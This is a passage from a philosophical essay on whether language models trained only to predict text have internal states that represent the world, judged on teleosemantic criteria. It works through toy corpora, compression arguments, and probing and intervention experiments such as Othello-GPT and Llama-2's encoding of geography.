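| Actual capital | Writers who put "Warsaw" | Average gradient | Change in the weight |
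|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | 95% | −0.70 | +0.0007 |
| Kraków | 95% | −0.70 | +0.0007 |
| Warsaw | 10% | +1.00 | −0.0010 |
| Kraków | 10% | +1.00 | −0.0010 |

The training update depends on the text, so it would stay the same if a country's capital changed but the writing about it didn't. Setting weight decay aside, the gradient reaches zero when the model's probability for each next word matches the share of writers who use that word. Training therefore pushes the model towards a probability of 0.95 for "Warsaw" if 95% of writers use it, even when all of them are wrong.

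Sober's distinction between *selection of* and *selection for* helps explain why this matters. His example is a child's toy, a closed tube containing balls and several shelves, with holes that get smaller from each shelf to the one below. When a child shakes the tube, only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and these all happen to be green. There is selection of green balls, because they end up at the bottom, but selection for being small, because their size gets them through the holes. A small red ball would also fall through, and a large green one would stay at the top.

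A trait's function depends on what the trait was selected for. Evolution selected the frog's habit of snapping at black specks because it brought in food. On Williams's argument, truth is incidental to what pretraining selects for, as the specks' blackness is in the frog's case. People mostly write the truth about capitals, so pretraining produces models that usually complete sentences about capitals truly, but it selects their dispositions to give true answers because those answers are likely.

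One might reply that truth is more closely involved in training than the paint is in sorting the balls. The paint has no effect on the balls' size, whereas the location of Poland's government has a large effect on what people write. If green paint made balls shrink, it would be part of the reason why green balls reach the bottom, even though the holes sort only by size. Similarly, the facts about Poland may be part of the reason why training favours "Warsaw", even though the loss depends only on words.

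The table alone doesn't refute this reply. It shows that when the text and the facts differ, training updates favor matching the text, but something similar is true of frogs. Catching flies has helped frogs because well-fed frogs leave more offspring. If a disease made well-fed frogs leave fewer offspring, selection would reduce fly-catching, but nobody concludes from this that evolution never selected frogs for catching food.

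Williams's side has a better answer. When a frog snaps at a fly, the snap brings in food and the food leads to offspring, so getting food is a step between the behaviour and its reward. The truth of a model's output is not such a step, because it does nothing to lower the loss. Writers put "Warsaw" because Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and that fact also makes the output "Warsaw" true, but the loss would be just as low if the output matched the text and was false. So the argument seems to succeed for outputs. Training selects a base model's answers for being likely, and any tendency they have to be true is a by-product of that selection.

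Williams limits this conclusion to the task of the whole system. A model whose only task is to produce likely words might still contain states whose function is to correspond to the world. Suppose a prompt suggests that the writer knows little geography. A model could first represent a country's real capital and then give a false answer, because such a writer would probably get it wrong. The model as a whole would have succeeded at its task, and the state representing the real capital would also have performed its function.

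It is equally conceivable that a model has no such state and relies directly on statistical relations between one group of words, such as "China", "France" and "Poland", and another, such as "Beijing", "Paris" and "Warsaw". Knowing the model's task doesn't tell us which mechanism it has. Williams's argument therefore shows less than Butlin's was meant to, since Butlin inferred from the whole model's task that its states could not represent the world.

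### Co-occurrence statistics and human beliefs

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* draws a conclusion about the internal states themselves. It concerns both activation vectors and *features*, the more specific patterns that researchers identify within them. The argument has this general shape:

1. On the teleosemantic account, a state can represent the world only if it has the right history of selection.
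2. Current language models face serious difficulties in meeting that requirement.
3. So the states of pretrained models represent co-occurrence statistics, meaning facts about which words appear together, and fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs.

These beliefs are the ones people express in text and in their annotations of a model's outputs. So on this view, neither stage of training leads to states that represent the world itself.

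A state without the right history wouldn't represent Poland, but it might not represent anything else either. To conclude that it represents statistics about words, one must also hold that pretraining selects states for carrying information about which words occur together. Williams's point about updates gives this some support, since the updates respond to word probabilities. But that point concerns which outputs pretraining rewards, and a state could help produce likely outputs by corresponding to Poland. The conclusion about internal states needs evidence that they contribute to those outputs in some other way.

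It is also hard to say which statistics a state would represent. "Sydney" may appear near "Australia" more often than "Canberra" does, yet "Canberra" may still be the likelier word after "The capital of Australia is". So the relevant statistics have to take account of the whole context. But many contexts are new. If nobody has ever written "My dentist's parrot insists that the capital of Poland is", the corpus contains no record of what usually comes next. A state that helped predict the next word there would have to track something more general, such as what people would be likely to write. A text-only theorist can accept this, but what people would be likely to write is not simply a pattern in the corpus, and it depends on what they know about Poland.

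*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) concludes that nothing guarantees a representational relation between the model and the world, because people supply both the training corpus and the later feedback and can alter either as they like.

The possibility that a corpus is distorted seems too weak a reason to deny that a model's states are about the world. If a teacher tells a class that Kraków is the capital of Poland, the pupils who believe it are wrong about Poland, not merely about what their teacher said. Relying on an unreliable source makes them more likely to be wrong, but it doesn't change what their beliefs are about. Similarly, a distorted corpus could make a model's states inaccurate without making them about something other than the world.

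In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) raises a more serious objection. Cojocariu argues that teleosemantics became credible by explaining organisms without language, which evolution selected for activities such as feeding and fleeing, and that it loses its explanatory force when philosophers apply it to systems that training selects for linguistic adequacy. On this view, a language model inherits its causal relation to the world from people, and its selection history connects it to the world only through human raters.

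Honeybees show that an indirect connection isn't always a problem. A bee that has found flowers performs a dance whose direction and length correspond to the flowers' location, and other bees use the dance to fly there. Teleosemanticists such as Millikan say that the dance, and the state it produces in a watching bee, represent where the nectar is, even though that bee has never seen the flowers. They say this because bees that respond correctly find nectar, which helps explain why bees still respond this way.

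A base model is like the second bee in that it gets its information from others. But pretraining has no equivalent of the bee's trip to the flowers, since the loss compares the model's predictions only with words. Cojocariu is therefore right that the usual examples of teleosemantics include a kind of success that pretraining doesn't. Like Williams's argument, this leaves open the possibility that some states help with prediction by tracking the world, but someone defending that view can't just reuse the explanation that works for bees.

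*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that a system can understand things about the world without having states directed at the world, so its conclusion about internal states doesn't rule out understanding. On this view, a model might understand a question about Poland even if none of its states had the function of tracking Poland.

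## Can tracking the world be selected as a means of predicting text?

Evolution favours animals that leave more offspring, but producing offspring isn't the function of every organ. Selection kept hearts for pumping because pumping helped animals survive and reproduce, yet a heart that pumps well in an animal that never breeds hasn't malfunctioned.

A defender of pretraining can apply the same pattern to a language model. Suppose a base model has an internal state that occurs when a passage describes a rainy day. The state raises the probability of words like "umbrella" and "puddle", which lowers the loss, so gradient descent keeps the weights that produce the state. Training would then have selected the state for tracking rain because tracking rain helps the model predict text. Williams's argument about likely and true words is compatible with this, since it concerns the task of the whole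 model and not the functions of its parts.

Goldstein and Levinstein reply to the "stochastic parrots" argument, which holds that language models merely reproduce patterns of words because developers train them only to predict the next word. They point out that some internal understanding of physics would help a model predict the words of a physics textbook. In teleosemantic terms, training a model to predict words would select for an ability to track features of the world.

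So far this describes only a possibility. A third eye at the back of the head would help a rabbit, but rabbits don't have one. A state has the function of tracking rain only if training produced it and kept it partly because of its connection with rain.

### Proximate and ultimate functions

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish between nested functions that they call *proximate* and *ultimate*. A language model's proximate function is to predict the next token, and its success at this depends only on text. An ultimate function is a broader task that the model achieves by predicting tokens, such as describing a real situation accurately, and success at such a task can depend on the world.

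These terms suit fine-tuning better than pretraining. A fine-tuned chatbot produces tokens in order to give a correct answer, so the tokens are the means and accuracy is the end. In the argument about pretraining, tracking rain is the means and predicting tokens is the end. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't always distinguish these two cases. In response to evidence that models' behaviour depends heavily on the statistics of their training text, they say that sensitivity to such patterns can be a means to ultimate goals. For a base model, they need the claim that tracking the world is a means of predicting the patterns.

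The reversal doesn't defeat the argument, since pumping is also a means to an end and is still the heart's function. But it limits the conclusion, because a state inside a base model could have the function of tracking rain even if the model as a whole had no function of providing people with information about rain.

### Memorising sentences or tracking the weather

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that pretraining creates strong selection pressure for states that track *latent variables*, which are unobserved conditions that help to explain the training text. They point out that people can describe the same situation in a vast number of ways. A model could memorise the sequences of words in these descriptions, but representing the latent variables behind them takes fewer weights, and the difference grows with the number of descriptions for each condition.

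A small invented corpus illustrates the reduction in loss. Each document reports one day's weather in ten sentences, and half the days are rainy and half sunny. On rainy days, the writer draws each sentence at random from 8 phrasings, such as "The pavements are wet", and on sunny days from 8 others. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, so a sentence predicted with probability 1/16 adds 4 bits and one predicted with probability 1/8 adds 3.

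A model that ignores the earlier sentences has to give each of the 16 phrasings a probability of 1/16. Its loss is 4 bits per sentence, or 40 bits for the document. A model with a weather state also has a loss of 4 bits on the first sentence, but that sentence reveals the weather and leaves only eight possible phrasings for each of the other nine, which add 3 bits each. The total is 4 + 9 × 3, or 31 bits.

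However, a model can reach 31 bits without a weather state. It could store a table of 256 entries, with a row for each of the 16 sentences and a column for each sentence that might come next. In the row for "The pavements are wet", each rain sentence has a probability of 1/8 and each sunny sentence has a probability of 0. A model with a weather state needs only 16 labels, marking each sentence as "rain" or "sun", and one bit for the current document's weather. With 80 phrasings for each kind of day, the table would need 25,600 entries, while the model with a weather state would need only 160 labels and the same one bit.

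Once training is complete, both methods have the same loss, so any pressure towards the weather state has to come from somewhere else. It could come from limited memory, as in Søgaard's argument about Shakespeare, or from the speed of learning. After twenty documents, about a quarter of the 128 possible pairs will not have occurred yet, and a model that fills in its table pair by pair will predict those pairs badly. By then all 16 sentences will almost certainly have appeared, and they can be sorted into two groups by which ones share a document. The weather state therefore lowers the loss on new documents sooner, and gradient descent can act on that difference while it lasts.

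Networks sometimes replace memorised answers with a more compact method. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of hours on a clock. The network first memorised its training examples and did badly on new sums. After 10,000 passes through the data, it had learned a general method that places the numbers on a circle, and it then lost the memorised answers. But the structure it found was arithmetical, so training can favour a compact solution even when there is no condition in the world for that solution to track.

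### Prediction and compression

Coelho Mollo and Millière support their argument with a mathematical equivalence between predicting text and compressing it. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, explain this equivalence through arithmetic coding, which uses a model's predictions to make a compressed file. The method divides the interval from 0 to 1 in proportion to the probabilities the model gives each possible next item. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual item, divides that part in the same way, and continues until the end of the text. The file records a number inside the final interval, and a narrower interval takes more digits to pick out.

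With the weather state, the first sentence of a document shrinks the interval to 1/16 of its size, and each later sentence shrinks it to 1/8 of what remains. The final interval is 1/2³¹ wide, so it takes about 31 bits to specify, which is also the document's loss. In general, lowering the next-token loss is the same as shortening the compressed text.

The equivalence covers only the text, but decompressing the file also requires the model. Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for the ordinary program gzip. When they counted the model as part of the compressed file, the total was 14,008.3% of the original size.

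Coelho Mollo and Millière add that when a structured part of the world generates the text, the most efficient compression divides the problem according to the causes of the text. This goes beyond the equivalence, and it is much more plausible if the size of the model counts. Suppose each entry in the table of sentence pairs takes 8 bits to store and each weather label takes 1. Ignoring the short program that each method needs, the totals in bits are:

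| Documents | Ignoring earlier sentences | Table of pairs | Weather labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,000 | 3,100 + 2,048 = 5,148 | 3,100 + 16 = 3,116 |
| 1,000 | 40,000 | 31,000 + 2,048 = 33,048 | 31,000 + 16 = 31,016 |

The table of pairs saves 9 bits a document, so it takes about 228 documents to save as many bits as the table itself uses, while the labels reach that point after two. But pretraining doesn't minimise these totals, because, as Delétang and colleagues note, the standard loss ignores the model's size. They also mention another count, which adds the length of the training program to the loss on each piece of text as the model first encounters it. This count favours whichever method learns faster. It is also closer to real pretraining when the model sees each document only once, so it supports the argument better than the equivalence alone.

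Good compression also doesn't show what a model's states are for. Chinchilla was trained mainly on text, yet it compressed patches of photographs to less than half their original size, while the image format PNG compressed them only to 58.5% of their original size. It would be strange to conclude that training on text had given Chinchilla's states the function of tracking the objects photographed.

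### The information bottleneck

Coelho Mollo and Millière also rely on the *information bottleneck*, a principle that does put a price on what a representation retains. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, explain that the best representation minimises this quantity:

I(X; Z) − β × I(Y; Z)

Here X is the input, Z is the internal representation and Y is what the model has to predict. I is mutual information, the number of bits one variable carries about another, and β sets the weight given to predictive information. In the weather corpus, let X be the latest sentence and Y the next one. A representation of the exact sentence holds 4 bits about X but only 1 bit about Y, because only the weather affects the next sentence. A weather state holds 1 bit about X and the same 1 bit about Y. The quantities are 4 − β for the exact sentence and 1 − β for the weather state.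 Lower is better, so the weather state is better by 3 whatever the value of β.

This establishes that an ideal representation would keep the weather and discard the wording. The pretraining loss contains no term for I(X; Z), so whether training produces such a representation is an empirical question. Conklin and colleagues measured both kinds of information during the pretraining of OLMo2 7B, an open model with seven billion weights. Information about the output rose first. Later the model lost information about its input, approaching the ideal as its loss levelled off. Smaller models did not compress their input as well. The measurements mostly used single tokens as labels, and never more than four in a row, so we can't tell from them whether the model kept information about anything like the weather.

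Other research casts some doubt on the general principle. Conklin and colleagues report earlier findings that compression may depend on the type of unit in the network, and that networks can generalise without compression. *What do your logits know?* (2026) also notes that networks need not reach the ideal bottleneck, and that even the late layers of language models contain very rich information.

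Another difficulty is that Y is text. The bottleneck keeps whatever helps predict the next sentence, and in this corpus one bit does that. The formula gives the same result whether that bit is described as "it is raining" or as "the next sentence will be one of these eight".

### Grouping histories by what follows

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, give a more exact account of what a predictor needs to remember. They group together histories that lead to the same probabilities for all possible continuations, and call each group a predictive state. In the weather corpus, the roughly 268 million possible nine-sentence openings (2 × 8⁹) fall into just two groups. The current group is the minimum a model must remember to predict as well as possible throughout.

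Training can produce states that track the source of the data, at least in simple cases. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) studies transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained on sequences from an artificial process with hidden states. An ideal observer of the sequences would assign a probability to each hidden state, and these probabilities form a fractal pattern. The networks' activations contained nearly the same pattern.

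Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, proves that a model can reach the lowest possible loss only if its internal state determines the best possible next-token probabilities. So a perfect predictor of the weather corpus has to carry information about the weather. But it can encode that information in many ways, because any reversible change to the encoding leaves the predictions the same if the output weights change to match. The state can also contain information that doesn't affect the predictions. Even the table of sentence pairs meets Hong's condition, since the row in use reveals whether the day is rainy.

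These results guarantee that certain information is present, but a function depends on why it is there. The results also don't identify the latent variables. Predictive states follow distinctions in the text, which can differ from distinctions in the weather. If reporters used the same eight sentences for rain and for sleet, one state would cover both. If two newspapers described rain in different words, rain would correspond to two states.

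The states can still be about more than text. A frog may have one state for several species of fly because the differences between them have never mattered to frogs, and that state can still be about flies. But if a language model's states do have content about the world, that content may not match human categories, as Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in their Brains Blog post. By contrast, *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) derives conditions under which prediction recovers latent concepts, and takes those concepts to be human abstractions. It concludes that language models imitate people's model of the world, not the world itself.

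### From useful to selected

Even if tracking the weather would improve a model's predictions, training might produce an easier way to get the same improvement. Suppose every report in the weather corpus begins with the reporter's name, and Anna always works on rainy days and Ben on sunny ones. Encoding the name takes 1 bit and each of the ten sentences takes 3, so the total is again 31 bits. A state that records only the name is as useful as one that tracks the weather, and it may be easier to learn because the name is always in the same place.

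The two methods would give different predictions if Ben filled in for Anna on a wet day. A model that relied on the name would keep giving high probabilities to sentences about sunny weather, even after several sentences about puddles, while a model that used all the evidence about the weather could correct its predictions after the first one. But no such document occurs in training, so training doesn't favor the more robust method.

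Models do seem to learn such shortcuts. According to *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), models trained on routes through a city can predict the next step almost perfectly and still fail to encode the street network. They then produce impossible routes, and small disturbances make their performance much worse. Training often didn't give these models a map, even though one would have been useful to them.

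Even without a shortcut, it can be hard to say what training selected a state for. Williams warns that a match between a model's states and the world may be a side effect of a match with the statistics of text. For instance, researchers have found that models' states for colour words are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves. This is perhaps because people's use of colour words follows a similar arrangement, and the model may be using only the patterns of words. Similarly, the weather state matches both the rain and a group of eight sentences.

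The state's match with the rain helps explain why the state is useful. Rain causes both the sentences the model has already processed and those it has to predict, so a state that matches the rain helps the model predict the later sentences from the earlier ones. The truth of the model's output, by contrast, does nothing to lower the loss. But in such a simple corpus, the text-only explanation seems just as good. The state helps because the eight rain sentences always appear together, which is a short and complete description of the pattern.

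The text-only explanation gets worse as the text becomes more varied. In ordinary writing, rain goes with wet pavements, cancelled cricket matches, late buses, flooded cellars and poor ice cream sales. Suppose a single state helped a model predict all of these, including combinations that never occurred in its training text. A text-only account of what the state tracks would be a long list of phrases. It wouldn't explain why those phrases belong together, or why the state also helps with a new phrase about a bride borrowing wellington boots. Saying that the state tracks rain explains both. On the selected-effects theory, a state's function depends on what explains its persistence, so this is a good reason to say that training selected the state for tracking something outside the text.

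The argument from pretraining is most convincing when one condition in the world affects text in many ways and a single state helps predict all of those effects. A determined sceptic could still insist on the list, and false weather reports raise the separate question of whether the state tracks the rain or what reporters believe about it.

### Why only limited domains?

Coelho Mollo and Millière restrict their claim to limited domains, and their main example is Othello-GPT, a model trained on moves from the board game Othello. The board position determines which moves are legal at every turn, so tracking it helps with every prediction. Ordinary text, by contrast, has few rigid rules, and most conditions in the world affect only a little of it.

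A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that only one document in a thousand mentions the weather, in just two sentences. A weather state reduces the cost of those sentences from 8 bits to 7, which is an average saving of 0.001 bits a document. Now take a weight that helps to produce the state, and suppose it gets a gradient of −0.8 from the one document and zero from the other 999. The average gradient is −0.0008. At the rate of weight decay used earlier, an average of −0.05 could hold a weight steady at 0.5, but this one could hold it only at 0.008. (Real training methods rescale gradients, which can give rare evidence more influence than this.)

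The calculation, though, depends on how often a condition affects the text and by how much, so strict rules are probably not what matters. Strict rules ensure that a game position affects every move, but some conditions outside games also have widespread effects. A country's location, for example, affects what people write about its weather, trade, wars and neighbours. If the argument works for board games, it may also work for conditions like these, although shortcuts are harder to rule out in messy text.

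### Learning from examples in a prompt

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a pretrained model's states can also acquire world-involving functions while the model is in use. In *in-context learning*, a model given a few examples of a task in its prompt can often continue the task without any change to its weights. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 colour words paired with numerical codes for the amounts of red, green and blue in each colour. Given examples only of reds, the model could use them to predict codes for blues. Coelho Mollo and Millière count this task as world-involving because success depends on what the colours are like.

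Coelho Mollo and Millière describe learning at two levels. Pretraining adjusts the weights over a huge variety of texts, which produces a network that can learn from a prompt. When the network processes some examples, it infers the task and adjusts its activations to perform it. They cite research by Johannes von Oswald and colleagues in which transformers trained to predict sequences developed a procedure like gradient descent within their activations. They think such a procedure could "dynamically select" activation patterns that suit a task concerning the world.

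This might count as learning from feedback, since the prompt supplies the right answers for its examples and the procedure can reduce the errors on them. But the model gets no feedback on its answer about a new colour, so the process can favour an activation pattern only because it fits the examples. Patel and Pavlick also tested GPT-3 on directions in small grids, and in some prompts they rotated the grids so that "left" and "right" no longer had their usual meanings. The model quickly adapted. That is impressive, but it suggests that a model succeeds within a prompt by agreeing with the examples, and it would still succeed by that standard if the prompt gave the wrong colour codes and it continued the mistake.

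There is also evidence for a simpler mechanism with no selection within the prompt. Goldstein and Levinstein cite work by Sang Michael Xie and colleagues that found similarities between GPT-2's in-context learning and Bayesian inference, which uses evidence to revise the probabilities of hypotheses. The examples would then indicate which of many possible tasks the prompt contains, much as the first sentence of a weather report indicates whether the day is rainy. Riechers and colleagues define in-context learning broadly, as predictions improving as the context grows, and argue that it follows from minimising the next-token loss, at least for text like the training text. In the weather corpus, this improvement is the fall in loss from 4 bits for the first sentence to 3 for the next.

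If this is how in-context learning works, a new state gets its function as a chameleon's new skin pattern does, from a mechanism that past selection shaped. A state that occurs when the model is prompted for the code for cyan could have the derived function of tracking that colour, but only if pretraining had already selected the mechanism because it tracked colours. If pretraining had selected it only because it continued patterns of words, a few examples in a prompt wouldn't give the state that function.

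## What do experiments on models trained only to predict show?

Whether training to predict text produces states that track the world is partly an empirical question, which researchers investigate mainly with probes and interventions. A *probe* is a small, separate program trained to detect some condition from a network's activations. For example, researchers could run a model on thousands of weather reports, record its activations, and train a probe to predict from them whether each day was rainy. If the probe also succeeds on new reports, the activations carry information about rain.

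A model may not use the information that a probe decodes from its activations. Doctors can learn a lot from the sound of a heart, although the sound doesn't move the blood. Millière and Buckner call decoding "merely correlational" for this reason, and recommend also manipulating a model's internal states, which is called an *intervention*. For example, researchers might take the activations a model produces while processing a report of a sunny day, shift them until the probe classifies them as "rain", and let the model continue. If "umbrella" becomes more probable, the model was using the information.

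An intervention shows what a state does now, which is enough for a function on Cummins's account. The selected-effects theory also requires that training kept the state because it had that effect. This requirement adds fairly little in a neural network, because if a state still lowers the loss when training ends, the last updates were probably helping to preserve the weights behind it. But when two descriptions of a state, such as "tracks rain" and "tracks the eight rain sentences", fit its effects equally well, an intervention can't show which is correct.

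### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves such as "F4, F3". Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start, and its main training set was 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received no information about the rules, the colours or the shape of the board.

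In new games, Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorising games can't explain this. When Li and colleagues trained a model without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings, its error rate was still 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes, which just take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong at least 20% of the time. Slightly more complex probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time in the seventh of the network's eight layers. Goldstein and Levinstein raise the worry that a complex enough probe might compute the board itself, by reading the list of moves from the activations and applying the rules of Othello. But the activations of an untrained network also preserve some information about the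 moves, and the same kind of probe was wrong about 26.2% of squares there, so the probe's accuracy on the trained network depended mostly on what that network had learned.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that linear probes do work on the same network if they distinguish the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's, instead of black from white. This makes sense because the rules are the same for both players. It is also a small example of a model using different categories from the ones people first looked for.

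The interventions changed one square at a time. Suppose Black opens with F4, which turns the white disc on E4 black. White can now reply at D3, F3 or F5. If researchers alter the activations until the probe classifies E4 as white, the legal replies on the altered board are C4, D3, E6, F5 and G4. A model that uses its board state should stop predicting F3 and start predicting C4, E6 and G4. Othello-GPT's predictions generally changed in this way. No real game could produce this altered board, since playing F4 always turns the disc on E4. Goldstein and Levinstein note that the model could predict suitable moves even for impossible boards.

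More recent work has confirmed that the result doesn't depend on one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. All of them learned the board's layout, and the features they learned were very similar. In a test that used no labelled examples, the models were up to 99% accurate.

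### The moves fix the board

These experiments seem to support the argument that training can select a state for tracking the world as a means of predicting text. The main objection is that in Othello the rules and the list of moves together determine the colour of every square, so a state that tracks the board also tracks a property of the list. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves describe the rules as "essentially a kind of language", in which some moves are grammatical and others aren't. In English, the verb has to agree with the subject, and a state that tracks whether the subject is plural seems to be about language. Perhaps the state for E4 is also about language.

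The way the researchers made the training games adds to this doubt. A program generated the 20 million random games, and the only board was whatever record the program kept. That record was outside the text and helped to cause it, like the table of nonsense names in the imaginary corpus about Podra, but it is a very minimal world.

The objection is weaker than it looks if it relies only on the fact that the moves determine the board. Before satellite navigation, a ship's navigator could estimate the ship's position from a log of its speeds and headings, and mark it on a chart. The log entries determined where the mark went, but the mark represented the ship's position. It could also be in the wrong place if a current had carried the ship sideways or somebody had written down the wrong speed.

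Suppose Black opens with F4 at a real Othello tournament, and the person keeping the record writes "E3" by mistake. If Othello-GPT is given this record, its state will match the recorded move instead of the actual board. The state is wrong if its function is to track the board on the table, but correct if its function is to track the position that the written moves imply. Othello-GPT was trained on random games that contained no mistakes of this kind, so nothing in its history favours either description.

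Li and colleagues also trained a version on championship games between people, from a collection of about 140,000. Those games were played on real boards, so the transcripts could in principle have been wrong, though presumably nearly all were accurate. This version did worse. Its top prediction was an illegal move 5.17% of the time, and the best probe misclassified about 9.4% of squares.

Othello-GPT is good evidence that training on prediction alone can produce a compact state that sums up a hidden condition, and that the model uses this state. It undermines the view that such models only store lists of which tokens appear together. It is much weaker evidence about whether the state's function is world-involving, because in this game the hidden condition and the relevant property of the text always occur together.

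### Why training kept the board state

Keyon Vafa and colleagues have questioned how good the model's board is. Their tests, as Goldstein and Levinstein explain, are based on a theorem about formal languages. A model with a coherent board should allow the same continuations after any two games that lead to the same position, and it should distinguish games that lead to different positions by their possible continuations. Models that did well on ordinary tests varied in how coherent they were. The models of city routes described earlier, which could predict the next step but produced impossible routes, come from the same research.

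In Othello, the trouble arises mainly with different boards that happen to allow the same next moves. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain this by examining how the board state develops during training. At any point in a game, many squares have no effect on which moves are legal next, and a model could predict the next move perfectly while ignoring them. They identify three ways in which training could still produce a state for such a square:

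- The state might help with the very next move. By definition, this is impossible for a square that doesn't affect it.
- It might help with later moves, since a transformer can look back at its earlier activations when it makes later predictions.
- It might be a by-product of shared weights. A transformer uses the same weights at every point in the sequence, so weights that training strengthened because a square mattered at one point will also produce a state for that square at other points.

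To compare these influences, Rofin and colleagues trained a model and used linear probes to find its states for the squares. They then repeated the training run from the same starting weights, with the games in the same order, and divided each update into three parts. They measured how far each part moved the network towards its final states. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the totals, and a positive number means that the part helped to build the state.

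| Source of the update | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next move | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Predicting later moves | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Weights shared with other points in the game | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

The first source gives strong support to squares that affect the next move. Its support for the other squares is indistinguishable from zero, so the model represents them less accurately, but it still represents them because the other two sources contribute.

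This evidence about function is unusually direct because the researchers reran the model's training and measured it, whereas philosophers usually have to infer a trait's history from what it does today. Training built the states for squares because those states helped to predict moves, either at that point in the game or elsewhere. The contribution of shared weights also fits the idea of derived functions, since a state for an idle square can have the function of tracking that square if it comes from a mechanism that training kept for tracking squares.

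The measurements still don't remove the objection about the moves. All the influence in the table came from predicting moves, and the state was less accurate where the next move didn't depend on it. We would expect the same pattern if the state tracked only which moves can follow. But animals' senses are also better at detecting things that have mattered to them, and people don't usually doubt for that reason that the senses are about those things.

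Rofin and colleagues ran a related experiment on small language models trained on children's stories. They blocked the part of training that rewards a state for helping with later words, and the loss rose from 2.53 to 3.29. Probes could still identify parts of speech and other simple grammatical features about as well as before. But usefulness for later words did contribute to a feature for how far the story had progressed. The same might be true of a feature for a lasting condition such as the weather, which affects many sentences after the one that reveals it, but the experiment didn't test this.

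### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) probed Llama-2, a family of ordinary language models, for the locations of places around the world, in the United States and in New York City, and for the dates of historical figures, artworks and news headlines. The datasets included 39,585 places worldwide and 37,539 historical figures. Linear probes worked well on all of these. For places, they reached an R² of 0.88 to 0.91, accounting for about nine-tenths of the variation in latitude and longitude. For historical figures' year of death, R² was 0.79 to 0.84. Some individual units also responded reliably to a place's coordinates or to a date.

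The Othello objection doesn't apply here in its original form, because Warsaw's location can't be worked out from its name the way the position of every disc can be worked out from a list of moves. The model has to get the location from its training text. A modified objection is still possible, since the training text as a whole might contain a rough map. If people tend to mention nearby places together, a state that tracks where Warsaw is will also track which words appear with "Warsaw."

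In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested how much of the result could come from which words tend to appear near each other. The comparison used static word vectors, which are lists of numbers calculated from those patterns. Each word has the same vector in every context, and no network processes the name. Some comparisons averaged the vectors for the words in a place's name, and others used a single vector for the place's Wikipedia article. The table covers 5,984 places that the probes hadn't seen in training. "Order within countries" is the correlation between the real and decoded positions after differences between countries are removed.

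| Source of the vectors | R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error | Order within countries (latitude / longitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the name (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 |

Most of the variation in places' coordinates is between countries, so a probe can reach an R² of 0.89 without locating places accurately within countries. Predicting the average position of places in each country would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Most of Llama-2's advantage over the word vectors came from putting places in the right country. The dates showed the same pattern. The probes were fairly good at identifying a person's century but very poor at ordering people within it.

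Barenholtz also looked for words whose vectors were closest to those of places in a particular part of the world. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", and western ones to the names of American universities. A probe could use these words to estimate a place's longitude, even though none of them specifies one.

Another test left out a whole continent when training the probe, then used the probe to predict the positions of places there. For every kind of vector, the predictions were worse than a constant guess at the average position of the places being tested. This is some evidence against the claim that Llama-2 has a map of the world, because one might expect a probe that had learned to read the map in Europe and Asia to read it in Africa too. It isn't decisive, since a model could have a curved map that a linear probe can't extend to a new region.

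Barenholtz's findings show that accurate decoding is poor evidence for anything beyond word associations, especially when nobody has run the same probe on simple word vectors. Barenholtz doesn't conclude that language models lack models of the world, and the findings wouldn't justify that conclusion. Word vectors contain geographic information largely because geography influences what people write.

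In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain how the vectors come to encode geography. In their theory, how often two place names appear together depends mainly on how far apart the places are. They prove that a model trained on such frequencies, for an idealised set of evenly spaced places, will arrange its vectors so that a linear probe can recover the coordinates. The patterns they predicted for the 48 contiguous American states were similar to those in word vectors and in a large language model.

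Karkada and colleagues applied the same theory to the months of the year, whose vectors form a circle in calendar order. The circle remained when they removed all the information about how often months appear with each other, so it does not depend on neighbouring months often appearing together in text. They think it remained because the time of year affects many other words, such as "ski" and "beach".

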